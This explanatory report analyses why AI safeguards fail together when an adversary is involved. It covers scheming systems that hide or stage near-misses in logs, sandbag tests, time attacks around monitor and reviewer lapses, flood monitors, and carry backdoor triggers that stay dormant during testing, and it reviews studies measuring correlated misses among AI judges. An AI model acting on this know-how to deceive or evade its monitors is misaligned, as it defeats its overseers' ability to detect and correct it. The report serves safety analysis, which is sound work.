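An actor can also interfere with the record. Stuxnet sped up some centrifuges in short bursts, prevented the control panel from showing the change and then erased itself. It went undetected for 17 months. Failed attempts may be easier to hide. If an access control blocks an AI agent from copying a file it should not have, the log may show only a permission error, which is common in ordinary work. Suppose the actor in the third row of the table can disguise four of its five near-misses. The analyst now counts one near-miss and infers one joint failure instead of 95. Unlike a pump or a breaker, an AI agent may write some of the logs and summaries that its developer relies on.

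Staged failures also distort the estimate. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that an AI with hostile goals might underreport its progress and deliberately fail some of the harder tests to avoid causing alarm while it was still weak. It might also stage a near-miss by making a harmless attempt that it expected one particular safeguard to stop.

The effect of staged near-misses depends on how the analyst uses them. If the analyst applies a fixed ratio, they raise the estimate. Adding 90 staged near-misses to the five genuine ones would lead the analyst to the correct figure of 95 by accident. But near-misses are also evidence of how well the last safeguard works. Safeguard C stopped five attempts out of five in the invented log, so it could have had a miss rate of up to 52%. If the actor adds 55 staged attempts, C will have stopped 60 out of 60, and the upper limit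 falls to 6%. A developer might then reasonably decide to relax another safeguard and rely on C.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) note in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that a model aiming for a particular low score has to know which questions it could answer. If it overestimates its ability, it will deliberately fail too many and score below its target. They think the shortfall would be large and probably detectable for the models they tested.

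### Misjudged odds

The same difficulty affects the patience rule, because a patient actor has to judge its chances correctly. Barkan and colleagues asked language models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in turn, paying a dollar for a solved task and charging a dollar for a failed one. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and by the fifth contract was accepting only about half of the offers. GPT-4.1 barely changed and roughly broke even. The models' choices were close to rational given their own estimates, so their losses came from errors in those estimates. In a third experiment, on longer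 programming jobs, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

Other recent results also suggest that models would act too soon. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), the most overconfident model, a Gemini model, estimated its success rate at 77% after finishing its tasks, when the actual rate was 22%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models can often describe their uncertainty accurately, yet act as if mistakes had almost no consequences, even under severe penalties. This conflicts with Barkan and colleagues' finding that models' decisions follow their estimates. The disagreement matters little for near-misses, because models would make failed attempts whether they overestimated their chances or disregarded their own uncertainty.

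The number of near-misses an overconfident actor produces depends on the safeguards. Suppose the actor in the table acts when it thinks its chance of success is at least 90%, but overestimates every chance by 30 percentage points. It will act whenever the true chance is at least 60%, producing 80 near-misses and 320 joint failures. The developer gets far more warning than from an accurate actor, but more than three times as many joint failures, and the one-to-one ratio is still wrong by a factor of four. Now suppose the safeguards are good enough that no opportunity has more than a 50% chance of success. An accurate actor with the same threshold would never act. One that overestimated by 55 points would act on 300 of 1,000 opportunities and fail in about 170, producing that many near-misses. Overconfidence is most useful to the developer when the safeguards are strong, because an accurate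 actor would then leave nothing in the log.

Relying on this for long would be unwise. Barkan and colleagues tested models available by late 2025 and warn that calibration could improve quickly. Claude models were already becoming less overconfident from one generation to the next. The experiments measured programming ability, and a model might judge its chances of getting past a monitor more or less accurately than it judges its programming ability. Barkan and colleagues suggest testing this directly by asking models how likely they are to get hidden sabotage past a monitor.

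### Haste, rivals and probing

An actor with accurate judgement may still have reasons to hurry. Suppose an AI system can make only one attempt, which either gives it everything it wants or ends its chances. Each time it passes up an opportunity, it has a probability P of still being in service for the next one, where its odds of success fall in the same range.

At the best threshold, acting and waiting are worth the same. Acting is worth t. Waiting is worth P times the value of the next opportunity, which falls below t with probability t (the system then waits again, which is also worth t) and otherwise brings an attempt with an average chance of (1 + t)/2. The value of the next opportunity is therefore t² + (1 − t)(1 + t)/2, or (1 + t²)/2, and the threshold satisfies

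t = P(1 + t²)/2

| Chance of still being in service | Best threshold t | Chance that the attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 | 37% |
| 90% | 0.63 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.87 | 7% |
| 99.9% | 0.96 | 2% |

Holding out for t = 0.9 makes sense only if P is at least 99.4%. If opportunities came weekly, the system would have to expect to stay in service for about three and a half years, or six months if they came daily. A scheming system therefore has a reason to act on worse odds if its developer replaces models often, and can wait for better odds if it gets many opportunities a day. The calculation also assumes that the system loses everything when its developer replaces it. Bostrom considered a system that accepts its own termination because it expects the engineers to build a successor with similar goals. Such a system would have much less reason to hurry.

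Human attackers differ in the same way. Axelrod and Iliev observe that the stakes are roughly constant for criminals who exploit stolen credit card details, so their best policy is to use a method as soon and for as long as they can. The Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco hit 30,000 workstations and contained mistakes that suggested haste. The company noticed it promptly and cleaned up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that Iran felt it needed to show quickly that it was not passive after Stuxnet.

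Attackers with rivals also wait less, because a rival may use the same weakness first and cause the defender to fix it. This pressure can be weak, though. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that over three years other people independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% of the vulnerabilities found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, so someone who had found one could usually keep it in reserve without losing it.

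An attacker who knows nothing about the safeguards has to probe them to learn which attacks are likely to work, and probes often fail. The attacker who chose at random among three types of attack failed about ten times before its first success. But an attacker with a copy of the filter can practise in private. An AI system might learn about its safeguards without testing them, from documents in its training data or code it has helped to write.

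For these reasons, a public chatbot should collect many near-misses. Thousands of people try to misuse it, most with little patience and little idea of their odds. If its log contained no near-misses, the developer should suspect that the logging had failed. Even with many near-misses, the developer would learn little about the model itself from the log. A patient system that makes one attempt at t = 0.9 has a 95% chance of adding no near-miss, however many human users have failed.

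### Whether deceptive AI systems would give early warning

People have proposed testing a new AI system for a long time in a closed environment before releasing it. Bostrom objected that a capable system with hostile goals would behave well until humans could no longer stop it, and only then turn on them. He called this the treacherous turn. It amounts to the patience rule with very high stakes and a threshold close to 1. Bostrom allowed for one brief chance of warning, after a system first thinks of deceiving its developers and before it learns to hide the thought.

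The opposing view, AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "sordid stumble", is that a system with bad goals would give itself away through some clumsy act before it became good at deception. LessWrong's reference entry *Treacherous Turn* says the choice between the two views depends on how common deception is, how complex and fragile human values are, and whether it is easier to train robust abilities than robust alignment. A stumble is less likely, for example, if many kinds of training reward general ability while few reward having exactly human goals, because the system would then become competent, and able to hide, long before its goals were right.

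Those who expect warnings usually point to how developers build AI today. Abilities are uneven, so a system could be excellent at programming and poor at predicting what a monitor will notice. Companies also replace their models often, which gives a scheming model a reason to act early. If several systems have hidden goals, the least careful may act first and expose the rest. This last argument is weaker if most deployed systems are copies of one model, since they would probably share its threshold for acting.

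People also disagree about whether a deceptive system would cheat on minor things or wait for a chance to seize power. Axelrod and Iliev's formula suggests that minor attempts are worthwhile if they are easy to hide or if minor gains are most of what the system can hope for. They are not worthwhile if discovery leads to retraining and a much larger gain may come later. Someone who expects minor cheating to provide a warning is therefore assuming either that the system does not look far ahead or that it does not expect to lose much if it is caught.

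Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, objects that Bostrom's treacherous turn argument proves too much. Sceptical theists hold that suffering which looks pointless is no evidence against God, because God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Danaher thinks Bostrom similarly denies that an AI's good behaviour is evidence of good intentions. If no amount of good behaviour counts, IBM's Watson or Google's self-driving car might already be waiting for a chance to turn on people, which seems absurd. He compares this to Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, which is logically sound, though everyone rightly ignores it. But he also sees an argument that, if Bostrom is right about what a superintelligence could do, people should worry even more than Bostrom does, and perhaps stop AI research altogether.

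The patience rule supports a position between these conclusions. Watson's good behaviour counted as evidence because Watson, like the sun, could not estimate its chances of getting away with anything. Good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as a system gets better at recognising when it is safe to misbehave, and researchers can partly measure that ability, for instance by testing whether models notice that they are being evaluated. Danaher is right that unlimited suspicion would be paralysing, but the selection argument doesn't require it.

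Early warnings may also be hard to recognise. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that research so far has not been rigorous enough to support strong claims either way about whether current AI systems can scheme. It compares the field to earlier attempts to teach apes language, which created excitement but failed because of researcher bias, a lack of rigour and unclear standards of evidence. A developer who catches an AI agent trying to evade a safeguard may face the same dispute over whether the agent was scheming, confused or too eager to finish its task. Several AI agents were caught trying to evade safeguards in 2026, so some systems do act before they are likely to succeed, but we can't tell from those incidents how many others held back.

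### Reading an empty log

guive's *Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion* points out that how much an observation reveals about scheming depends on its likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the observation if the system is scheming, divided by its probability if it isn't. For an empty log, the ratio depends on what kind of schemer the system would be.

Suppose a developer initially gives a new system a 90% chance of being harmless, a 5% chance of being a clumsy schemer that takes almost any opportunity, and a 5% chance of being a patient schemer that waits for a 90% chance of success. The safeguards are strong enough that over several months no opportunity offers anything close to that chance, and the incident log stays empty. A clumsy schemer would almost certainly have left some trace, so the developer can rule that out. A harmless system and a patient schemer would both have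 left the log empty, so their relative odds don't change. The probability that the system is harmless rises to 94.7%, and the probability that it is a patient schemer rises from 5% to 5.3%.

The overall probability of scheming has therefore fallen by nearly half, more than Bostrom's argument seems to allow. But the remaining risk comes entirely from the kind of system that near-misses are least likely to reveal. Another year with no logged near-misses under the same strong safeguards would leave the 5.3% unchanged.

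An empty log is more informative if the system had good opportunities to misbehave and didn't take them. Suppose the developer arranges 50 occasions on which misbehaviour appears almost certain to succeed, and the system takes none. If a patient schemer, wary of traps, would have had a 10% chance of taking each one, it would have had about a 0.5% chance of passing up all 50. The probability that the system is a patient schemer then falls from 5.3% to about 0.03%. But if a patient schemer can recognise all 50 as tests, it will pass them all up, and the probability stays at 5.3%.

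## How one decision can defeat several safeguards at once

An AI system that recognises tests can weaken several safeguards by behaving well during those tests. Developers may use the results to decide whether to release the system, how closely to monitor it and how much of its work people should check. If the system behaves well only when tested, all of these decisions will be too lenient. An analyst who treated the safeguards as independent would overestimate the protection they give together.

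### Three routes to coordinated failure

Safeguards may share a weakness, so that one technique gets past all of them. One safeguard may control or supply the others, so that defeating it disables the rest. Or the safeguards may have unrelated weaknesses that a single actor exploits at the same time. The remedies differ. A second filter from another company may remove a shared weakness, but it won't stop an AI agent that has found the administrator's password for both filters.

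Shared weaknesses seem to be common among AI models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues of programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than independence would predict. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. A possible reason, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways. The study covered programs rather than safeguards, but developers also use AI models as filters and monitors, which could share weaknesses for the same reason.

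*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) uses a shared tool interface as an example of one component that supplies the rest. Models read files and run commands through this software, so an attacker who can alter what it returns can mislead both an agent and its monitor at once.

The order in which safeguards run can have a similar effect. Suppose an automated monitor misses 5% of harmful actions, and a human reviewer misses 10% of those they examine. If the reviewer examines every action and the two fail independently, 0.5% of harmful actions get past both. But reviewers can rarely read everything an agent does, so they often see only what the monitor flags. The 5% that the monitor misses then get through, as do the 9.5% that it flags but the reviewer wrongly approves. The total is 14.5%, 29 times as many, and an adversary who can fool the monitor doesn't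 need to fool the reviewer too.

Conventional analysis can miss an adversary's choice of timing. Engineers often use fault trees, diagrams that break a system's failure down into basic events such as a jammed lock or a fire. Where a failure requires two independent events, they multiply the probabilities. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) surveys fourteen methods for analysing accidents and attacks together. One method assumes that attackers try to cause the basic events themselves, and the paper's example is an intruder who sets off a fire alarm to release a safety lock. If accidental alarms and intruders each occur on one night in a thousand, independently of each other, they should coincide on one night in a million. If the intruder sets off the alarm, they coincide on every visit, which is one night in a thousand. An AI agent might do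 the same by flooding its monitor with long outputs and taking the harmful step while the monitor is behind.

### The internet's root servers

Littlewood and Strigini's example of the thirteen root name servers shows how much the value of redundancy depends on the attack. The servers back each other up, so the system can keep working as long as one of them does. The example covers both floods of traffic and an intruder who wants to corrupt the servers' data or software unnoticed.

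An intruder who has to guess a separate, well-chosen key for each of thirteen servers needs thirteen times the effort of guessing one. If all the servers share a defect that opens a back door, the extra effort is minimal. Suppose that guessing a key takes a week, while finding the defect takes ten weeks and using it takes a day per server. Having thirteen servers instead of one then adds twelve weeks to the first attack but only twelve days to the second.

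The intruder might also need to penetrate only one server, if damage there could subtly subvert the whole set. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the servers would then form a series system, which fails if any part fails. Extra servers make such a system weaker. If an intruder has an independent 1% chance of penetrating each server, the chance of penetrating at least one of thirteen is about 12%.

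Using different software on different servers reduces the risk from a shared defect. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 2004 that the root servers probably had some of this variety. The Root Server Operators' *Root Server System 2026 Technical Diversity Report* (2026) lists four name-server programs and three families of operating system, spread over thousands of sites. A defect in one program is therefore unlikely to expose every server to attack. But the operators deliberately don't disclose how widely they use each program. This is reasonable, since the information could help an attacker, but it means outsiders can't work out how many servers one defect would affect.

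An attacker with enough hijacked computers can flood servers with traffic without exploiting a software defect. An attack on 21 October 2002 affected nine of the thirteen servers, according to SANS, a security training organisation. CAIDA's *Nameserver DoS Attack October 2002* describes the visible effect on users as slight and invites evidence to the contrary.

A much larger flood came on 23 December 2025. Root Server Operators' *December 2025 DDoS against multiple DNS root servers* (2026) reports that it lasted just under ten minutes and peaked at over one terabit per second across all the servers. The operators recorded starting times within about two minutes of each other. Prins's *Global timeout event root DNS* reports a spike in unanswered requests that day at ten of the thirteen servers, ranging from 10% to 60% depending on the server.

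If two servers each had one accidental ten-minute outage a year, at random times, the outages would overlap about once in 26,000 years. That figure might be correct for accidents, but it would be useless for predicting the December attack, in which one decision was enough to target many servers together. The attack was too short to do much harm, because other computers keep copies of the root servers' answers for up to two days. An attacker would have to keep the servers down for much longer than ten minutes to cut off most users.

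### A cause that stays dormant during testing

Records of accidental outages are little help in estimating how likely safeguards are to fail together in a deliberate flood, because those records don't include the cause that would link the failures. A model with two safeguards and a trigger shows how large the resulting error in estimated dependence can be.

Suppose that each time an AI system acts, a trigger is either on or off. The trigger could be a secret phrase in the prompt, a date, or a scheming system's judgement that nobody is testing it any more. While it is off, each of two safeguards misses 1% of harmful actions, independently of the other, so both miss 0.01%. While it is on, both safeguards fail together half the time and both work the rest of the time.

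Suppose a developer runs a million tests with harmful actions, all with the trigger off, and finds 100 joint failures. This gives a precise estimate of the joint failure rate with the trigger off, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.008% to 0.012%. But the test results would be the same whether the safeguards always or never failed together with the trigger on.

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it would produce the same data. Someone who visits a street only by day, for example, can't find out whether its lamps work, however often they go. This is a worse problem than the shortage of data on multiple failures in nuclear plants, where the analyst's prior expectations matter less as more failures are recorded. With tests that never include the trigger, prior expectations matter just as much after a million tests as before the first. A developer who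 initially thinks the trigger is equally likely to make the safeguards fail half the time or to have no effect will still think so at the end.

The developer also doesn't know how often the trigger will be on after release. Both unknowns affect the joint failure rate:

joint failure rate = (share of actions with trigger off) × 0.01% + (share with trigger on) × 50%

| Share of deployed actions with the trigger on | Joint failure rate | Multiple of the rate in tests |
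|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 6 |
| 1% | 0.51% | 51 |
| 10% | 5.0% | 501 |
| 100% | 50% | 5,000 |

At 1%, the joint failure rate is about 0.51%, or about 51 times the rate in the tests. An actor who controls the trigger and needs to succeed only once can save it for one important action. The bottom row applies to that action, even if the trigger stays off for everything else.

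Monitoring each safeguard separately after release might not reveal the change. With the trigger on for 1% of actions, each safeguard's miss rate rises only from 1% to 1.49%. That is about fifteen misses in a thousand harmful actions instead of ten, a difference that could easily be chance. Their dependence changes much more. In tests, safeguard B missed 1% of the actions that got past A, but after release it misses 34% of them. In the covariance formula, the trigger is one of the circumstances that make up an attack x, and the tests never included it.

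Rarity alone would be a smaller problem. If the trigger were on in 1% of the tests as well, a thousand tests would produce about five joint failures, with less than a 1% chance of none. The developer would probably notice something was wrong even without knowing the trigger. A developer who correctly guessed the trigger could measure its effect in a few dozen tests. But if the trigger is one particular ten-digit number, a million random guesses have only a one in 10,000 chance of including it.

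In an experiment cited by Dung and Mai (2026) in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Hubinger and colleagues built a trigger like this into a language model, which then misbehaved if and only if its prompt contained the trigger. Training on human feedback, on examples of good behaviour and against deliberate attacks could all fail to remove this backdoor, even in combination. The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive several safeguards, but not how often one would arise without anybody putting it there.

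### Seven alignment techniques and their failure modes

Dung and Mai try to identify in advance the conditions under which several safeguards might fail together. The safeguards they consider are alignment techniques, which are methods of building or training an AI system to behave as intended. AI companies often say they will combine several such techniques.

Three of Dung and Mai's seven techniques fit easily into current training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses ratings from another model that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

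The other four are further from standard practice or work differently. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits difficult tasks into easier ones for AI systems to solve, then uses the results to train stronger systems. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals.

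They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Drawing on the literature, they chose seven general failure modes and argued for each of the 49 pairs of technique and failure mode whether the failure mode applied. They concluded that it did in 27 cases and did not in 19, and left three undecided.

| Failure mode | Techniques it could defeat, out of 7 |
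|---|---|
| The system generalises from its alignment training in dangerous ways | 6 |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 |
| Strong deceptive tendencies emerge early in training | 4 |
| Training on a narrow task produces broad misbehaviour | 4 |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | 4 |
| AI systems collude with each other | 3 |
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | 2 |

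RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are all vulnerable to the same five of the seven failure modes, so adding the other two to RLHF covers none of its gaps. By contrast, debate and representation engineering share only one definite failure mode, dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, though they note that nobody has yet shown debate working in a highly capable general system.

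The analysis is not based on experiments. Dung and Mai call it exploratory, and the table entries are their own judgements. Some entries don't match the text. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as free of both. They also conclude that extreme capabilities are a failure mode for Scientist AI, but the table marks this as unclear. Following the text in all three cases would raise the count from 27 to 30. They leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, so we can infer little from the results about the filters, monitors and reviewers that a company would add after training.

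Two techniques can also share a failure mode without always failing together. Early deception might give each technique a 10% chance of failing, independently of the other, or it might make both fail every time. Dung and Mai's analysis would treat these cases alike. In terms of the trigger model, they list some possible triggers and the techniques each might affect, but they don't estimate how likely each trigger is to occur or how often the techniques would fail together if it did.

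### What an intelligent adversary can and can't arrange

One could also object that the overlap between failure modes hardly matters against an intelligent adversary, who can make unrelated failures happen at the same time. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, similarly argues that an attacker can probe every safeguard and target the weakest point of each. A sufficiently capable attacker might get through any number of weak safeguards with very little extra effort. For example, no number of ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs will stop a government that has secret ways into the software. In such a case, OscarD would prefer one highly secure safeguard.

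Differences in attackers' skill can create dependence even between safeguards with nothing in common, so comparing the safeguards' designs would not reveal it. Suppose that half of all attackers have a 90% chance of defeating any given safeguard and the other half have a 10% chance. The average is 50%, so if ten safeguards failed independently, about 0.1% of attackers would defeat them all. With this mix of attackers, about 17% would, nearly all of them from the skilled half.

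Overlap still matters despite this objection. An adversary who finds a weakness shared by two safeguards can stop searching, but if the weaknesses are separate, the adversary has to find both and exploit them together. How much harder this is depends on effort, secrecy and separation.

An agent can find it much harder to defeat two safeguards at once if it can't see when they lapse. Suppose a monitor and a human reviewer each lapse independently during 1% of an agent's actions, so both lapse during about one action in 10,000. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day and can see both kinds of lapse will get a chance to attack when both have lapsed about once a day. If it can see only the monitor's lapses, an attack during one of them has just a 1% chance of coming when the reviewer has lapsed too. A developer can hide the reviewer's lapses by, for example, choosing actions for review at random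 on a machine the agent can't read. If each harmful action has a 10% chance of selection, reviewers have an 88% chance of examining at least one of twenty.

The effort a plan takes matters because each additional step can fail or attract attention. If a plan needs five separate preparations and each has a 20% chance of being noticed, only about a third of such plans will go unnoticed. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* makes a similar point about human institutions, where oversight makes it harder for one person to do harm quietly and for several people to do it together. OscarD accepts that weak safeguards can delay an attacker or raise the alarm, and that several of them may be very useful if their failures are uncorrelated.

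Kolb and colleagues survey one method whose developers make a related argument, that an attack step will very rarely do harm if it can do so only in combination with several unlikely, independent events. Kolb and colleagues remark that the same is true of any event. The argument also assumes that the attacker can't cause the other events, but the intruder with the fire alarm could cause them.

Physical separation makes it harder to defeat several safeguards at once. Littlewood and Strigini note that an enemy with limited resources is unlikely to attack two distant sites at the same time. An attack on one then makes an attack on the other less likely, so their failures become negatively correlated. They add that distance may offer no protection against attackers who use hijacked computers across the internet. For safeguards against an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to distance is probably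 a monitor on a separate machine with its own passwords. Even then, as *SAGE* (2026) shows, adding safeguards cannot bring the provable joint failure rate below the share due to common causes.

These limits may be weaker for AI systems than for people. A developer may run thousands of copies of a model, and the copies can share the work of an attack, much as a large group of agents joined a common attack in July 2026. Coordination usually requires messages, which a monitor might find, but copies may not need them if they would all make the same decision in the same circumstances.

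## Experiments that measured dependence between AI safeguards

Copies of a model can also fail together when they serve as safeguards. Two studies measured how often AI safeguards miss the same things. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of rules and four AI judges on a fixed list of agent actions. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used an automated attacker that knew which safeguard it faced and adapted to it.

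### Rules and AI judges on a fixed list of actions

Yang's list contains 1,119 actions that an AI agent might take, mostly commands and pieces of code. Of these, 560 are dangerous enough to block and 379 are safe to allow. He left the other 180, which call only for a warning, out of the comparison. The rules look for suspicious patterns in the text of a command. Each of the four judges is a general-purpose language model that reads the command and returns a verdict. Three are Claude models from Anthropic, and the fourth is from OpenAI. Every safeguard examined every action, so the results have the same form as the invented log of 1,000 attempts.

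The table gives results for the 560 dangerous actions, counting a request for human review as a catch.

| Pair | Miss rate of each | Both miss | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet | 10.5% and 17.0% | 8.8% | 1.8% |
| Rules and Claude Haiku | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
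| Rules and Claude Sonnet | 13.4% and 17.0% | 1.8% | 2.3% |

Haiku missed 29 (49%) of the 59 actions that Opus missed, nearly five times its usual miss rate. The rules missed 7 of those 59 (12%), slightly below their usual rate. Fitting a beta factor to Haiku and Opus gives about 0.46, far above the 0.01 to 0.10 typical of well-designed redundant equipment.

Yang converts such results into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers, meaning the number of independent safeguards that would give the same protection:

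n = log(joint miss rate) / average of log(miss rate of each safeguard)

The value of n is 2 for two independent safeguards and 1 for two safeguards with equal miss rates that always fail together. For Haiku and Opus, n is 1.32. Adding the second judge cut the miss rate roughly in half, from 10.5% to 5.2%, whereas an independent judge of the same quality would have cut it by a factor of more than nine. Combining all three Claude judges gives an n of only 1.47, while combining the rules with a single Claude judge gives between 1.94 and 2.13.

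If the miss rates differ, complete overlap gives the minimum value, which is slightly above 1 because the better safeguard's miss rate is below the pair's average. Yang reports this minimum next to each measured value. For Opus and Sonnet, the minimum is 1.12 and the measured value is 1.21, so the two judges' misses overlap almost completely.

Using a second judge from a different company would hardly have helped. Yang also ran a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on most of the actions. Together, the DeepSeek and OpenAI judges were equivalent to 1.26 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude judges under the same scoring. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar pattern for nine AI judges that classified about 1,000 items, again with no attacker. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent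 judges by a standard formula for effective sample size, 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39). All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one item in the whole set.

The results also depend on what counts as a catch. The OpenAI judge asked for human review in 47 of the 560 dangerous cases, more often than any other safeguard. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if a request for review counts as a catch, and 9.8% if it doesn't. It flagged 21 dangerous actions that the three Claude judges had missed, blocking 13 and referring 8 for human review, but the experiment had no human reviewer. Yang found that five conclusions reversed or changed substantially depending on the scoring rule, and he recommends reporting results under both rules.

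Even without an attacker, a safeguard can change while its developer is measuring it. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the provider answered 50 of 112 batches with the older Opus 4.8, and in 36 of these only a version field in the log showed the switch. Versions can differ greatly, as when Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a repeat of the test. The pattern of dependence varied less than the miss rates. With every version fixed and requests for review counted as misses, pairs of judges amounted to between 1.20 and 1.37 layers, and the rules combined with one judge amounted to between 1.88 and 2.18.

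### How independent the rules were

Seven joint misses are too few to show that the rules and Opus fail independently. The 95% interval for their joint miss rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be almost twice the predicted 1.4%. Yang also specified a stricter test before he computed its results. It required the odds ratio to lie between 0.5 and 2 with reasonable confidence. This ratio is 1 when two safeguards fail independently and higher when they tend to fail together. None of the four pairs of rules and judge passed, and three had too little data to pass even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1. Yang concludes that he detected no dependence between the rules and the judges, but did not establish independence.

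The 560 dangerous actions come from three test sets, and pooling them may have made the rules look more independent of the judges than they are. In the pooled data, the odds ratios between the rules and the four judges range from 0.72 to 2.19. When Yang compared actions only within the same set, the ratios rose to between 1.74 and 3.96, though none was statistically distinguishable from 1. The likely reason is that the rules were weakest on a set where the judges missed very little, so in the pooled data the rules and judges seem to miss different actions. A favourable attack mix can produce a negative covariance in much the same way.

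That set covers cloud services, identity systems and automated software builds. The rules missed 46 of its 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9%, compared with about 6% on each of the other two sets. They missed more because they did not cover this kind of work, not because anyone had altered them or tried to evade them. A developer who measured the rules on either of the other sets and then gave the agent cloud tasks would have underestimated the miss rate by a factor of almost nine. Even if the rules remained independent of the judge, on this set they would let through about half of what the judge missed, instead of about 6%.

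Yang then added a package of rules for cloud services. It reduced the rules' total misses by 20%, but on the cloud set it did not reduce the number of actions missed by both the rules and a judge, whichever judge was used, because the judges had already caught everything the new rules caught. A developer who looked only at the rules' accuracy would have counted the package as an improvement in safety.

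All three test sets come from Yang's own project. He also ran the rules and the Claude judges on another team's collection of risky commands, and each safeguard missed most of the 558 commands that all of them judged. When the rules were paired with a judge, the overlap in their misses was only about midway between independence and complete overlap. Most of the overlap seemed to come from commands that were difficult for every safeguard.

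An adaptive attacker would mainly want the few actions that get past every safeguard. Of the 560 actions, 7 got past both the rules and Opus, so an attacker picking from the list at random would need about 80 attempts on average to find one, and could then repeat it. Yang says his results put no limit on the success of an attacker who searches for such actions.

### Three quantities under an adaptive attack

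Alotaibi and Ahmed had such an attacker, although against different safeguards. They protected Vicuna-7B, a small language model that anyone can download, and then repeated the work on Llama-2-7B, which refuses harmful requests far more often. Their seven safeguards were

- a separate guard model that classifies requests and answers,
- two filters that look for unusual text,
- two probes that read the protected model's internal activity,
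- an instruction that encourages the model to refuse, and
- a wrapper that submits several altered copies of a request and follows the majority of the responses.

The attack program tried to elicit 100 harmful behaviours listed in a public benchmark. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times against each safeguard, which gave 300 attempts per safeguard.

An adaptive attacker makes it harder to say what "failing together" means. The request that gets past a text filter is usually different from the one that gets past a guard model, even when both seek the same behaviour. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore separate three quantities. Behaviour-level co-vulnerability is the extent to which an attacker can get the same behaviours past each safeguard separately, with a new request for each safeguard. Prompt-level co-failure is the extent to which safeguards fail on exactly the same request, which is what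 the covariance formula describes. The assembled-stack residual is the share of behaviours that an attacker still obtains when all the safeguards are in place.

Suppose, as an invented example, that separate attacks on safeguards A and B succeed on the same 60 of 100 behaviours, but B would stop every request that beat A, and A would stop every request that beat B. The failures then overlap completely when counted by behaviour and not at all when counted by request. An attacker who faced both safeguards at once might still find new requests that beat both for 20 behaviours, or for none, and the separate tests would not show which.

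In an earlier version of their work, Alotaibi and Ahmed mistakenly described safeguards as failing on the same inputs, when the inputs in their tests were different. Yang's safeguards all read the same actions, so he did measure prompt-level co-failure, but only for actions that nobody had adapted.

### The same attack with no safeguards

When each safeguard was attacked separately on Vicuna, the guard model let through 3% of attempts and the other six let through between 65% and 75%. The attack succeeded 74% of the time without any safeguard, so most of the six had no measurable effect on it. Behaviours that got past one of the six also tended to get past the others. The correlations for the fifteen pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of shared blind spots.

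Alotaibi and Ahmed checked this by running the attack on the undefended model three times, with different random choices in the search. Success in one run had an average correlation of 0.62 with success in another. At a success rate of 74%, two independent runs would both succeed on about 55 of the 100 behaviours, and a correlation of 0.62 raises this to about 67. These runs involved no safeguard, and they agreed largely because some behaviours are easier to obtain from Vicuna than others.

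Five of the fifteen pairs of safeguards had correlations above 0.62, by at most 0.026. The three comparisons between undefended runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, and the uncertainty interval for a typical pair of safeguards was 0.34 wide. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the failures of any two safeguards are more correlated than the results of repeating the attack without safeguards. It also doesn't show that the safeguards are independent, since a correlation of 0.6 is far from zero.

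Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how much of the association came from the difficulty of the behaviours by adjusting for how often each behaviour got through without safeguards. On Vicuna, the average correlation among the six weaker safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of it. On Llama-2, the correlation fell from 0.285 to 0.187, a share of 34%. With a second attack method on Vicuna, the share was 48%. Yang's similar estimates for his judges ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other safeguards he used to measure difficulty and how he counted requests for review. These shares vary too much for a developer to apply one system's figure to another.

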